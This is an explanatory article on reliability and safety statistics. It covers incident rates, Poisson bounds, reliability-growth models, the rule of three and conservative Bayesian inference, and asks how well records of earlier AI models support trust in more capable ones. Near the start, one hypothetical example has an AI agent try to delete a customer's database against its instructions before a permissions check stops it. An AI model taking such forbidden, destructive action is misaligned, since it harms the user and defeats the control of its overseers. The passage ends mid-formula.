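# When declining incident rates justify trust in increasingly capable AI systems

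## What does a falling incident rate measure?

An incident rate is the number of times a system has caused harm or broken a safety rule, divided by how much it has been used. Engineers track these rates for aircraft, cars and industrial plant, and a rate that falls over years of use is a familiar reason to trust a machine. Civil aviation is the usual example. Airlines must report severe incidents so that investigators can learn from them. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) point out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* that accident rates have fallen continuously over the decades in which such reporting has been in place.

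AI developers now reason in a similar way from deployment records, which show what happened while people used their earlier models. But the model a developer wants to vouch for is often a more capable successor to the one that produced the record, a complication that aviation mostly avoids.

### Counts and rates

An incident is a recorded event in which a system caused harm or broke a stated safety rule, though definitions vary. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, reserves "AI incident" for actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It classifies events that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses, as "AI hazards". If an AI agent tries to delete a customer's database against its instructions and a permissions check stops it, the event is a hazard under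 the paper's definitions, but a company that counts broken rules would log an incident. Two companies with identical systems could therefore publish quite different totals.

The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, which is the amount of use in which incidents could have occurred. For a car, the natural unit of exposure is miles. For AI agents, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) suggests counting tool calls (each time a model operates other software) or hours spent on tasks. The table gives invented figures for an AI assistant whose use is growing quickly.

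| Quarter | Tasks (exposure) | Incidents | Incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 million | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 million | 60 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 million | 96 | 8 |
| 4 | 30 million | 150 | 5 |

The incident count nearly quadruples over the year, while the rate falls by three quarters. Both figures are accurate. Someone worried about the total harm to the public has reason to look at the count, but anyone asking whether the assistant has become more dependable needs the rate.

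Real data can show the same pattern. Pan and colleagues counted disengagements, the moments when a car left autonomous mode, in two years of Californian test records for four self-driving car companies. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox had 58, at a rate about seven times as high (0.593 per thousand miles). Collections of AI incident reports usually lack a measure of use, such as miles driven, so Pan and colleagues decline to compute rates from them.

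A badly chosen denominator can be as misleading as a missing one. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, discuss a proposal to call an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. In most hazardous work, a failure is imaginable at any of the 86,400 seconds in a day, so an organisation with a fatal accident every day would count as highly reliable. They recommend comparing accident rates for a particular activity over a common period of operation.

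### What goes into the rate

A single incident rate combines many failure modes, which are the distinct ways a system can fail. An assistant might invent a legal citation, for example, or send a private file to the wrong person. In *Dependability and its Threats*, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell define a failure as a departure from correct service, which can happen either because the system does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the job.

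If each failure mode produces incidents at its own rate, the overall rate is the sum. It falls when engineers find a mode and remove it. The common modes tend to turn up first and their repair brings the largest gains, as the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) explains in its account of how the US military tests equipment. (Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers find and fix faults, and statisticians have built forecasting models around it.)

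But the rate also depends on the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that the system encounters in use. Suppose that the assistant in the table never improves, and causes 38 incidents per million hard tasks and 2 per million easy ones all year. In the first quarter, half of its tasks are hard, so the rate is 20 per million. By the fourth quarter, many new users have arrived with simple requests and only one task in twelve is hard, so the rate is 5 per million. These rates match the first and last rows of the table, even though the system has not changed. To say why an incident rate fell, one therefore has to know something about both the system and its use.

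Severity, the amount of harm an incident does, is a separate matter again. Perset and Aranda grade it: a serious incident involves a death, for example, or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a disaster disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope. Pan and colleagues combine frequency and severity in a simple measure of risk:

risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

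The incident rate measures only the first factor. They add that severity is often heavy-tailed for AI agents, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic, so average severity can depend on events that hardly affect the incident count.

### The part played by chance

Even with the system and its use held fixed, the number of incidents will vary from month to month. The standard model of this variation is the Poisson distribution. It applies when incidents occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the true rate is λ and the exposure is n, the expected number of incidents is λn, and the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

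P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

When five incidents are expected, the chance of exactly five is only about 18%. The chance of two or fewer is about 12%, and of nine or more about 7%. Small counts are therefore poor evidence of a trend. A drop from seven incidents in one month to three in the next may be due to chance. If ten incidents fall at random across two equally busy months, the second month will get three or fewer about one time in six.

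Bishop and colleagues use a similar model that treats operation as a series of demands, such as trips or miles. Each demand has the same small chance of a mishap, called the probability of failure on demand. When failures are rare, the two models give nearly the same results.

The assumption of a constant rate can still be used when incident rates are falling. The usual method is to approximate the changing rate with a separate constant rate for each week or month, much as short straight lines can approximate a curve. The statistics handbook of NIST, the American standards agency, describes this method.

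Independence is harder to arrange. A faulty update can cause a burst of incidents in a single week, which makes the counts vary more than the Poisson model allows. Pan and colleagues found this extra variation in the Californian car data. Waymo's disengagement rate appeared to be falling by about 2% a month, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the estimate) of 1.1 percentage points, which is weak evidence of improvement. But the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice what the model predicted. Correcting for that raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero. The declines at two other companies, Cruise and Pony AI, were steeper and remained distinguishable from zero after the correction. For Waymo, Pan and colleagues advise continuing to monitor the rate and not reporting progress.

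### Confidence bounds and Bayesian probabilities

A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate. In the fourth quarter of the invented table, the estimated rate is 5 incidents per million tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.2 to 5.9 under the Poisson model. The first-quarter interval is about 14 to 27. The intervals are far apart, so chance is a poor explanation for the fall, but a change in the mix of tasks could still explain it.

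When a system has had no incidents, dividing incidents by exposure gives a rate of zero, which Bishop and colleagues say is likely to be optimistic. An assessor can instead calculate an upper bound. Suppose a system completes a million tasks without an incident. If its true rate were 3 incidents per million tasks, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−3), or about 5%, and at any higher rate the chance would be smaller. The 95% upper confidence bound is therefore 3 incidents per million tasks.

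The 95% describes the method. An assessor who calculates bounds this way for many systems will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty. This is often misread as a 95% probability that the true rate is below 3 per million. That probability would also depend on how plausible a low rate was for this system before anyone ran it, which the calculation does not include.

A Bayesian analysis estimates how probable each possible incident rate is, given the record. The assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each rate based on what they knew beforehand, and updates it according to how well each rate would have predicted the record. Suppose only two rates are possible, 1 per million tasks and 5 per million. The chance of completing a million tasks without an incident is 37% under the lower rate and 0.7% under the higher. After such a record, an assessor who began with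 even odds should give the lower rate a probability of 98%, while a sceptic who began by giving it 1% should now give it about 36%. Both have calculated correctly from the same record, but they still disagree about whether the system is good because they started with different priors.

A Bayesian analysis estimates how probable it is that this system is safe enough, which is what people want to know. Its main difficulty is that someone has to supply the prior. Bishop and colleagues complain that assessors often choose one for mathematical convenience, and so reach conclusions that follow correctly from premises they cannot justify. In their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the prior beliefs they can defend, then draws the worst conclusion consistent with them.

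### Near misses, accidents and safety

Accidents are often too rare to give a usable rate, so people who assess safety also count more frequent events. RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018), a summary of the American research institute's work on self-driving cars, lists traffic violations and disengagements alongside crashes and injuries. Crashes and injuries are called lagging indicators because they measure harm that has already happened. Violations, near misses and disengagements are leading indicators, which are used as proxies for harm on the assumption that they go along with it. Because leading indicators are more frequent, they allow meaningful comparisons with ordinary cars after far fewer miles, according to RAND's full report.

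But the link to harm needs its own evidence. For example, human safety drivers differ in how much risk they tolerate, and companies give them different instructions, so the disengagement rate can fall because drivers have become more relaxed. The count also leaves out any dangerous manoeuvre during which the driver did not take over. Bishop and colleagues would ideally base safety claims on every potential accident, but they concede that an assessor may have to rely on the serious ones, since only those are reliably logged.

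Reliability also differs from safety. Reliability is dependable performance of an intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions, while safety is freedom from harm. A self-driving car that fails to leave the garage is unreliable but quite safe there. A system that is reliable but unsafe is more worrying. Dulac and colleagues stress that accidents can happen when every component works as designed but the components interact unsafely. In an AI example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no individual part appears to have failed.

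The safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety" (quoted in *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*). Bishop and colleagues separate the two less sharply. They treat accidents as a kind of failure and a safety requirement as a requirement that accidents be improbable, so the same statistics apply to safety and reliability. The two positions seem compatible as long as the incident rate counts the harmful events. On either view, a falling rate of software crashes would not be evidence of safety.

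### From a falling rate to trust in a successor

People seldom spell out the whole argument from a good record to confidence in a new system. In full it has four steps:

1. **The recorded incident rate fell.** This assumes that the definition of an incident and the measure of exposure stayed the same throughout.
2. **So the true incident rate fell.** This assumes that the drop is too large to be chance and that the record did not come to miss a larger share of incidents.
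3. **So the present version is safe enough in its present use.** This assumes that someone has said how much harm is acceptable, that the remaining rate and severity fall within that limit, and that present use resembles the use behind the record.
4. **So a more capable version will be safe enough too.** This assumes that whatever kept the old version's incidents rare and mild will do the same for the new one, including in any tasks that only the new one can perform.

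For AI models, the last step is often a continuity argument that a new model is probably safe because similar earlier models showed no serious problems in use. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of a bolder version, in which people could conclude from years of falling accident rates that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is".

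## How do reliability-growth models turn past failures into a forecast?

A reliability-growth model is a curve that statisticians fit to the times of a system's past failures and then extend to estimate how often it will fail in the future. Engineers repair the system as those failures occur, and the models differ mainly in their assumptions about how the repairs affect later failures.

### Testing, finding the cause and fixing it

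The US defence department calls the repair process "test, analyze, and fix". Testers run the system until it fails, and engineers trace the failure to its root cause. They then change the design, parts or operating procedures, and test again to check that the change has removed the failure mode without introducing a new one.

Early repairs achieve more than later ones. Suppose, for example, that a machine has three failure modes, each occurring at random at its own constant rate.

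| Failure mode | Average time between failures | Chance of appearing in a 300-hour test | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 hours | 95% | 90% |
| B | 1,000 hours | 26% | 9% |
| C | 10,000 hours | 3% | 1% |

After 300 hours the engineers have almost certainly seen mode A, and fixing it removes 90% of the failures. Mode B will take about another 1,000 hours to appear, and fixing it removes only 9% of the original failures. Mode C might take 10,000 hours. The failure rate falls steeply and then slowly, even if the engineers work equally well throughout.

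### The power law

In 1964 the engineer J. T. Duane studied test records for complex aircraft accessories. He plotted the cumulative number of failures against cumulative test time, with both axes on a logarithmic scale, and the points lay close to a straight line. A straight line on such a plot corresponds to a power law:

N(t) = λt^β

Here N(t) is the number of failures up to time t, β is the slope of the line, and λ sets the scale. (In the Poisson formula for a constant rate, λ was the rate itself. Here it is only a constant in the curve.)

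Larry Crow gave Duane's line a probability model in 1974, and the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, or AMSAA, popularised it. In the Crow-AMSAA model, N(t) is the expected number of failures, and the failures follow a Poisson process whose rate changes over time. The rate at time t, called the failure intensity, is the slope of N(t):

failure intensity = λβt^(β−1)

If β is 1, the intensity is constant. If β is below 1, the intensity falls as testing goes on, which is reliability growth. If β is above 1, the system is getting worse. One divided by the intensity at time t gives the mean time between failures that the system would have if the engineers stopped changing it then.

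Suppose that testers stop a test at time T after recording N failures, at times t₁, t₂ and so on. The standard estimates, which make the observed failure times as probable as possible, are

β = N / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

λ = N / T^β

The sum includes every failure, and earlier failures add more to it. In a 1,000-hour test, a failure at 10 hours adds 4.6 and a failure at 900 hours adds only 0.1. Failures spread evenly over the test add about 1 each on average, so β is close to 1. If failures cluster near the start, the sum is larger and β is smaller.

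For example, a system with 20 failures in its first 1,000 hours and an estimated β of 0.6 has an intensity at 1,000 hours of 0.6 × 20 / 1,000, or 0.012 failures per hour. The mean time between failures is therefore about 83 hours. (Dividing 1,000 hours by 20 failures would give only 50 hours, because that average includes the period before the repairs.) If the curve continues to hold, ten times as much testing, or 10,000 hours, will increase the mean time between failures to 209 hours, about two and a half times as long.

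A target of 10,000 hours between failures is 120 times the mean time between failures after 1,000 hours of testing. Under this curve, the mean grows only as t^0.4, so the engineers would need 120^(1/0.4), or about 158,000, times as much testing, which is 158 million hours. A thousand machines running day and night would take 18 years to accumulate that, and would fail about 26,000 times in the process.

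Even this forecast is much less certain than it looks, because with only 20 failures the 95% confidence interval for β is about 0.37 to 0.89. Small changes in β within that range barely affect the estimate of present reliability, but they greatly change the long-term forecast.

| β | Mean time between failures at 1,000 hours | At 10,000 hours | Testing needed to reach 10,000 hours between failures |
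|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 hours | 316 hours | 10 million hours |
| 0.6 | 83 hours | 209 hours | 158 million hours |
| 0.7 | 71 hours | 143 hours | 14 billion hours |

### When growth stops

These calculations also assume that reliability keeps growing indefinitely. In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, the NASA engineer Harry Jones argues that it usually does not. He proposes a two-phase model in which the failure rate drops quickly for a short period, then stays constant for a long one.

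Jones tested the idea on 14 sets of failure times, most from military handbooks. His two-phase model fitted nine. Four others showed no growth, and their final failure rates were two to five times their initial rates. In the ten sets that improved, the final rate averaged 17% of the initial one. The improvement typically took about six failures and was over within the first quarter to half of the test.

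His main example is a set of 56 failures from the Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for people who run test programmes. The cumulative failure rate (failures so far divided by test time so far) was 1.43 at the first failure and 0.15 at the seventh. It was still about 0.14 at the fiftieth, when the test had run nearly eight times as long as at the seventh. Under a power law with β = 0.6, the rate would have fallen by more than half between those two failures.

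The evidence for the early drop is weaker than for the plateau. In the 56-failure set, the initial rate is one failure divided by the 0.7 units of time before it, and a single waiting time is a very noisy measurement. Even if a system's true failure rate never changed, its first failure would come sooner than average about 63% of the time, and the rate would then appear to decline at first. Ten of the 14 sets improved, which is 71%, not much higher than 63%.

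A plateau can also have more than one cause. The only failures left may be rare, random ones that are hard to design out, or the test may exist only to measure the failure rate. Jones would not expect reliability to grow in that kind of test, because nobody is fixing anything.

If growth in the worked example stopped at 1,000 hours, the mean time between failures would stay at 83 hours however long the test continued, and would never reach 10,000 hours. Jones (2024) warned that fitting a Duane or Crow curve without allowing for a plateau can give the false impression that growth continues forever.

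### Four models of software repair

Software does not wear out, and a program given the same input in the same state produces the same result. The timing of failures depends on when someone's use of the program happens to reach a fault, meaning a defect in the code that can cause a failure. Models of software reliability therefore need assumptions about how many faults there are, how often each one causes a failure, and how well programmers repair them.

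The Jelinski-Moranda model, from 1972, has the simplest assumptions. It assumes that a program starts with a fixed but unknown number of faults, all equally likely to cause a failure, and that each repair removes exactly one. If there were M faults at the start and each contributes φ to the failure rate, the rate after i repairs is φ(M − i). Each repair therefore lowers the rate by φ, and after M repairs the program has no faults left.

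Goel and Okumoto's 1979 model replaces these steps with a smooth curve, in which the expected number of failures by time t is a(1 − e^(−bt)). The curve levels off at a, the number of failures that would eventually occur, and b controls how quickly testing finds them. The failure rate declines towards zero on a fixed schedule, whether or not the programmers have found more faults than expected.

In practice, some faults cause far more failures than others. The Musa-Okumoto model of 1984 reflects this by having each repair lower the failure rate by a constant percentage, so early repairs reduce it by a larger amount than later ones. If the initial rate is λ₀ and the expected number of failures so far is μ, the current rate is λ₀e^(−θμ), where θ sets the size of the percentage cut. The model has no last fault, so the rate never reaches zero.

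Littlewood and Verrall's model, from the early 1970s, allows for bad repairs. It treats the failure rate after each repair as a random draw from a gamma distribution (a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers). The typical rate falls from one repair to the next if the programmers are generally succeeding, but any particular repair can raise the failure rate.

These differences may barely show in the failure record but still change the forecast a great deal. Suppose a program starts with 10 failures per 1,000 hours and has 5 per 1,000 hours after ten repairs. Both models can fit these two rates. Under Jelinski-Moranda, each repair has lowered the rate by 0.5, so another ten will bring it to zero. Under Musa-Okumoto, each repair has cut the rate by about 7%, so another ten will bring it down only to 2.5.

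The National Research Council wrote that reliability-growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development. Its main reason was that corrections sometimes introduce new defects, so reliability does not improve steadily. It also pointed out that the same program can have different failure rates under different operational profiles, which a model based only on time cannot represent. The Council saw more promise in predictions based on measurements of the code, such as how much of it programmers have recently changed.

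### Checking the forecasts

A model can fit past failures well and still forecast badly. Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025), a blog post reviewing the technical literature, concluded that no model for estimating software reliability is good enough yet. A related complaint is that researchers rarely compare their forecasts with the failures that follow. Littlewood responded in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (2025), a message to a system safety mailing list, that he had published methods for doing this about forty years earlier.

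The methods work through the record one failure at a time. At each step, the analyst uses the model to forecast the time to the next failure from only the failures so far. The forecast is a probability distribution, which might give a 50% chance of a failure within 100 hours, for example. The analyst then checks when the next failure actually occurred and notes the forecast probability of a failure by that time. If the forecasts are sound, these probabilities will be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them below 0.1 and about half below 0.5.

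A u-plot shows whether this is true. It plots the fraction of the recorded probabilities at or below each value between 0 and 1, and the line stays close to the diagonal if the model is well calibrated. If 35 out of 50 failures arrived before the forecast's median time, when about 25 should have, the line would be above the diagonal at 0.5 and the model would be too optimistic.

Recalibration uses the same errors to correct later forecasts. In this example, 70% of failures came before the model's median, so the analyst now assigns a 70% chance that the next failure will come before the model's next median. Adjusting every other point of the distribution in the same way produces a complete corrected forecast. This works as long as the model keeps making the same kind of error.

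A good u-plot is not enough, because errors can cancel out. A model that was too optimistic early in the record and too pessimistic later might still produce a line near the diagonal. To compare two models, analysts therefore also use the prequential likelihood ratio ("prequential" is a contraction of "predictive sequential"). After each failure they take the probability density that each model had given to the actual failure time, and divide one by the other. They then multiply the ratios together over the record:

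ratio of A to B = Π f_A(tᵢ) / f_B(tᵢ)

In this formula, tᵢ is the waiting time before failure i, and f_A and f_B are the densities that models A and B forecast for that time. If model A gives twice the density of model B at each of ten failures, the ratio reaches 2^10, or 1,024. A ratio that keeps rising shows that A is forecasting better than B.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used these tools when fitting several growth models to Waymo's disengagements. They report that choosing a model by how plausible its assumptions seem has not worked well, and that no single model has proved accurate everywhere. This is unsurprising, since projects differ in how unequal their faults are and how carefully programmers repair them. Even within one project, the model that has forecast best so far may not remain the best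 as more failures come in. Zhao and colleagues recommend running several models, recalibrating them and comparing their accuracy on the product being assessed.

Developing more models seems unlikely to help much. Littlewood, who stopped working on growth models many years ago, describes a "cottage industry" of small variations that brought only very minor gains in accuracy. He agrees with the critics that too little failure data has been published.

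More fundamentally, Zhao and colleagues point out that a model's past accuracy cannot give high confidence in its most important forecast, the one made after the latest change to the system. That change might have greatly increased the failure rate, but the model would continue to forecast the old trend until the next failure occurred. They consider growth models useful for managing a test programme when failures are plentiful, but unsuitable for deciding whether a safety-critical system meets a requirement that serious failures be very rare.

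### How defence agencies use the models

The US defence department uses reliability-growth models to plan tests, track progress and predict future reliability. To plan tests, managers draw a curve of the reliability they expect to reach at each stage and use it to decide how much testing to pay for. *Reliability Growth Guidance 3.0* from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, names PM2 and an extended version of Crow's model as suitable planning models for hardware and mixed systems.

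PM2 works with individual failure modes. Managers estimate what share of the initial failure rate they will try to fix, how long the repairs will take, and how effective they will be (the fix effectiveness factor). If a mode causes 4 failures per 1,000 hours and its repair has a factor of 0.75, the assumed rate after the repair is 1 failure per 1,000 hours. Reliability then improves in steps when engineers make repairs, which is more realistic than the power law's smooth improvement.

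In an example from the National Research Council's report, a system has to achieve 65 hours between failures in operational use. Planners aim for 90 hours by the end of developmental testing and allow for a drop to 81 hours when realistic conditions expose new failure modes. The margin between 81 and 65 makes it more likely that a short operational test will show that the system meets the requirement.

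The panel thought this use of the models reasonable, provided that managers base the expected growth on experience with similar systems. Little is known about a system at that stage, so no other method is clearly better. But the panel reports that a system's first test has too often produced far more failures than planned, sometimes more than planners had expected in the whole programme.

The panel accepted the models for tracking if analysts check their assumptions. Combining several tests gives a more precise estimate of current reliability than the last test alone. In many cases, though, the models seemed to serve only to fit a curve, and the panel doubted that they would then do better than ordinary regression. CSIAC's *Handbook of Software Reliability and Security Testing Part 2* (2013) advises against using a tracking model to assess the latest version or extrapolate to a later milestone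 if the model fits the data poorly because engineers changed the system during the test.

The panel was most critical of extrapolation. It did not support using growth models to predict when a system would reach a required reliability, or how reliable it would be at a later date, unless the model had first been comprehensively validated. It expected such validation to show regularly that the models could not predict "past the very near future". In a more lenient formal recommendation, it advised that where the assumptions remain in doubt, analysts should test how much their conclusions depend on the choice of model and should not forecast substantially into the future.

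The panel objected that time on test is often a poor guide to reliability, and that the models generally leave out the conditions of the test. Suppose engineers test a system in the cold, fix the failures they find, and then test it in the heat. It may fail more often in the second test even though it now has fewer failure modes.

New functions can have the same effect. When developers add software modules one at a time, a more advanced version may be less reliable than the one before it, because failures in the new module can outweigh the gains from repairing the old ones.

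## How much trouble-free operation does a claim of very rare failure need?

An assessor who does not trust a growth model's forecast can stop changing the system, run it, and measure how long it goes without failing. The best possible result is no failures, but even that supports a weaker claim than most people expect.

### The rule of three

In the earlier example, a million tasks without an incident gave a 95% upper bound of 3 incidents per million. The same calculation works for a clean record of any length. If each of n trials (miles, hours or tasks) independently has the same small probability p of failure, the bound is the value of p that satisfies

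(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Other confidence levels change only the numerator, which is 4.6 for 99% and 0.7 for 50%.

The rule implies that a clean record cannot rule out three failures in the next period of the same length. If an AI assistant completes 30 million tasks in a quarter without a serious incident, the upper bound on the rate of such incidents is one per 10 million tasks. At that rate, the next 30 million tasks would bring three serious incidents on average.

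Even this much depends on the testers noticing every failure, and on the trials resembling future use.

### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American road crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

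A larger fleet would finish the test sooner. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, calculated that 10,000 cars could finish in six weeks. But those cars would be unproven, and if they were as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill about three people during the test.

A car also has to be much safer than claimed to have a good chance of passing the test. A car exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, supporting the same claim takes about 435 million miles in total.

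Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to answer two harder questions, and did calculations for injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

| What the test must show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (if none occur) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
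| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row requires so much driving because an estimate that precise needs about 96 events, however long they take to occur. The third row allows for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Test-driving can therefore provide useful evidence about crashes fairly early, but Kalra and Paddock concluded that it could not establish a low death rate before the cars went on sale.

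### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation's target for a critical system is much stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that a system meets it would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

There is a case for a target this strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But at one failure per billion hours, a 10% chance implies only about 100 million flight hours. Even if the fleet flew all of them without a failure, the airline would have only a thirtieth of the evidence needed to show that it had met the target.

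Littlewood and Strigini wanted to know how long a system that has not failed can be expected to go on working. They began with an assessor who knows nothing about the system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. To represent this ignorance they used a flat prior, which treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible. The chance of surviving t₀ hours at rate λ is e^(−λt₀), so the clean run makes low rates more plausible, and the probability density of λ becomes t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over this distribution gives

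P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 91% chance of running another 100 hours without one, a 50% chance of running another 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of running another million. The assessor would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before the system had a 50% chance of running a billion more.

They conceded that a flat prior is unrealistic, since assessors usually know something about how a system was built. So they also considered an assessor who wants to conclude, after a 1,000-hour test, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In their example, this assessor has to give it a 46% chance before the test begins, and the test raises that figure only to 50%.

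This is because the assessor already expected the system to pass. For any prior, the chance of a further million hours without failure after a clean test is the prior chance of lasting 1,001,000 hours divided by the prior chance of passing the test. Here the prior chance of passing was 92%. A pass would raise confidence more for an assessor who had expected trouble. Someone who gave the system only a 50% chance of passing could reach the same conclusion from a 25% prior chance of lasting the full 1,001,000 hours, but 25% is still high for an untested system.

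### Other kinds of evidence

That faith might come from the developer's track record. If all of a developer's n earlier products met the requirement, and the assessor began with no opinion about its methods, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes this is 90%. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. (It also assumes that someone knows the earlier products met the requirement, which is the original problem again.)

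Mathematical proof can also provide evidence of reliability. Programmers can sometimes prove that a program satisfies its specification, but the proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and either description may be wrong. Combining a good track record, a proof and a long test without failures would justify more confidence than any one of them. Littlewood and Strigini expected the gain to be modest and to fall far short of what aviation demanded. They thought a manufacturer might well build a system that reliable, but would not know it until after very extensive use.

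Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, looked for shortcuts and reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

They then tried a reliability-growth model. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

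Engineers can add redundancy by having three teams write the same program separately and letting the majority decide each output. This helps less than it would if the versions failed independently, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

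Testing cannot easily show that a particular set of versions is better than this. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would estimate about 3 joint failures per 100 million hours, which is too low by a factor of more than 300. To avoid this error, testers would have to measure the joint failure rate directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

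Butler and Finelli found that testing can be practical for one kind of system, which receives inputs rarely but processes them quickly. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't shorten its test time this way.

### Twenty years later

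Faster computers have since made very large simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that this had eased the shortage of test data. But the assessor then has to trust the test oracle, the program or person that decides whether each output was correct, because even a billion simulated runs are poor evidence about a failure that the oracle cannot recognise.

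They thought their basic message was still valid, and found it discouraging that some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier. They also corrected a common misreading that they had set a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate, often given as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. What an assessor can show depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect.

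Testing could support the reliability claim that the Sizewell B reactor needed. Its designers originally wanted the software in the main protection system to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then showed that one in 1,000 was sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. About 4,600 representative demands without a failure would support that figure with 99% confidence. The regulators licensed the reactor on other evidence, and operational testing later supported the figure with high confidence.

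### Conservative Bayesian inference

For stricter claims, the main reply to these arguments is that an assessor can combine the record with whatever else they know. Littlewood and Strigini, who made these arguments, each contributed to the reply by helping to develop conservative Bayesian inference.

The choice of prior matters most when there are no failures. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for medical scans that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the reaction rate at 1.8%. But the older agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and a prior centred on that figure lowers the bound to 0.11%. Even priors meant to express ignorance give bounds ranging from almost zero to 1.8%.

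An assessor using the conservative method can start with one statement of confidence instead of a whole prior. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe this in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The statement might be "I am 99% confident that this system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000." Many priors fit that statement. The most pessimistic one puts 99% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly one in 2,000 and the other 1% on a system that always fails. The overall chance of failure on the next demand is then about 1.05%, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt.

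A single success rules out a system that always fails, so the worst case changes as the record grows. After 50 successes, the worst case puts the 1% at a failure probability of around 2%, which is high enough to do harm but low enough that the system could have passed the test. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand falls to 0.057%, not far above one in 2,000.

Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to road deaths. Their hypothetical company aims to make cars with 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, which would be 100 times safer than human drivers. It wants to show with 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Before the cars drive on public roads, the assessor is 90% confident that they meet the engineering goal.

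The worst-case prior for a record with no deaths again has two points. It puts the 90% exactly at the goal, because a car safer than that would be even more likely to produce a clean record and so would gain more from it. The other 10% goes just above the human death rate, since of all the rates that would make the claim false, this is the hardest for a clean record to rule out. Bayes' theorem then gives the odds that the claim is true after n miles without a death:

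odds = θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

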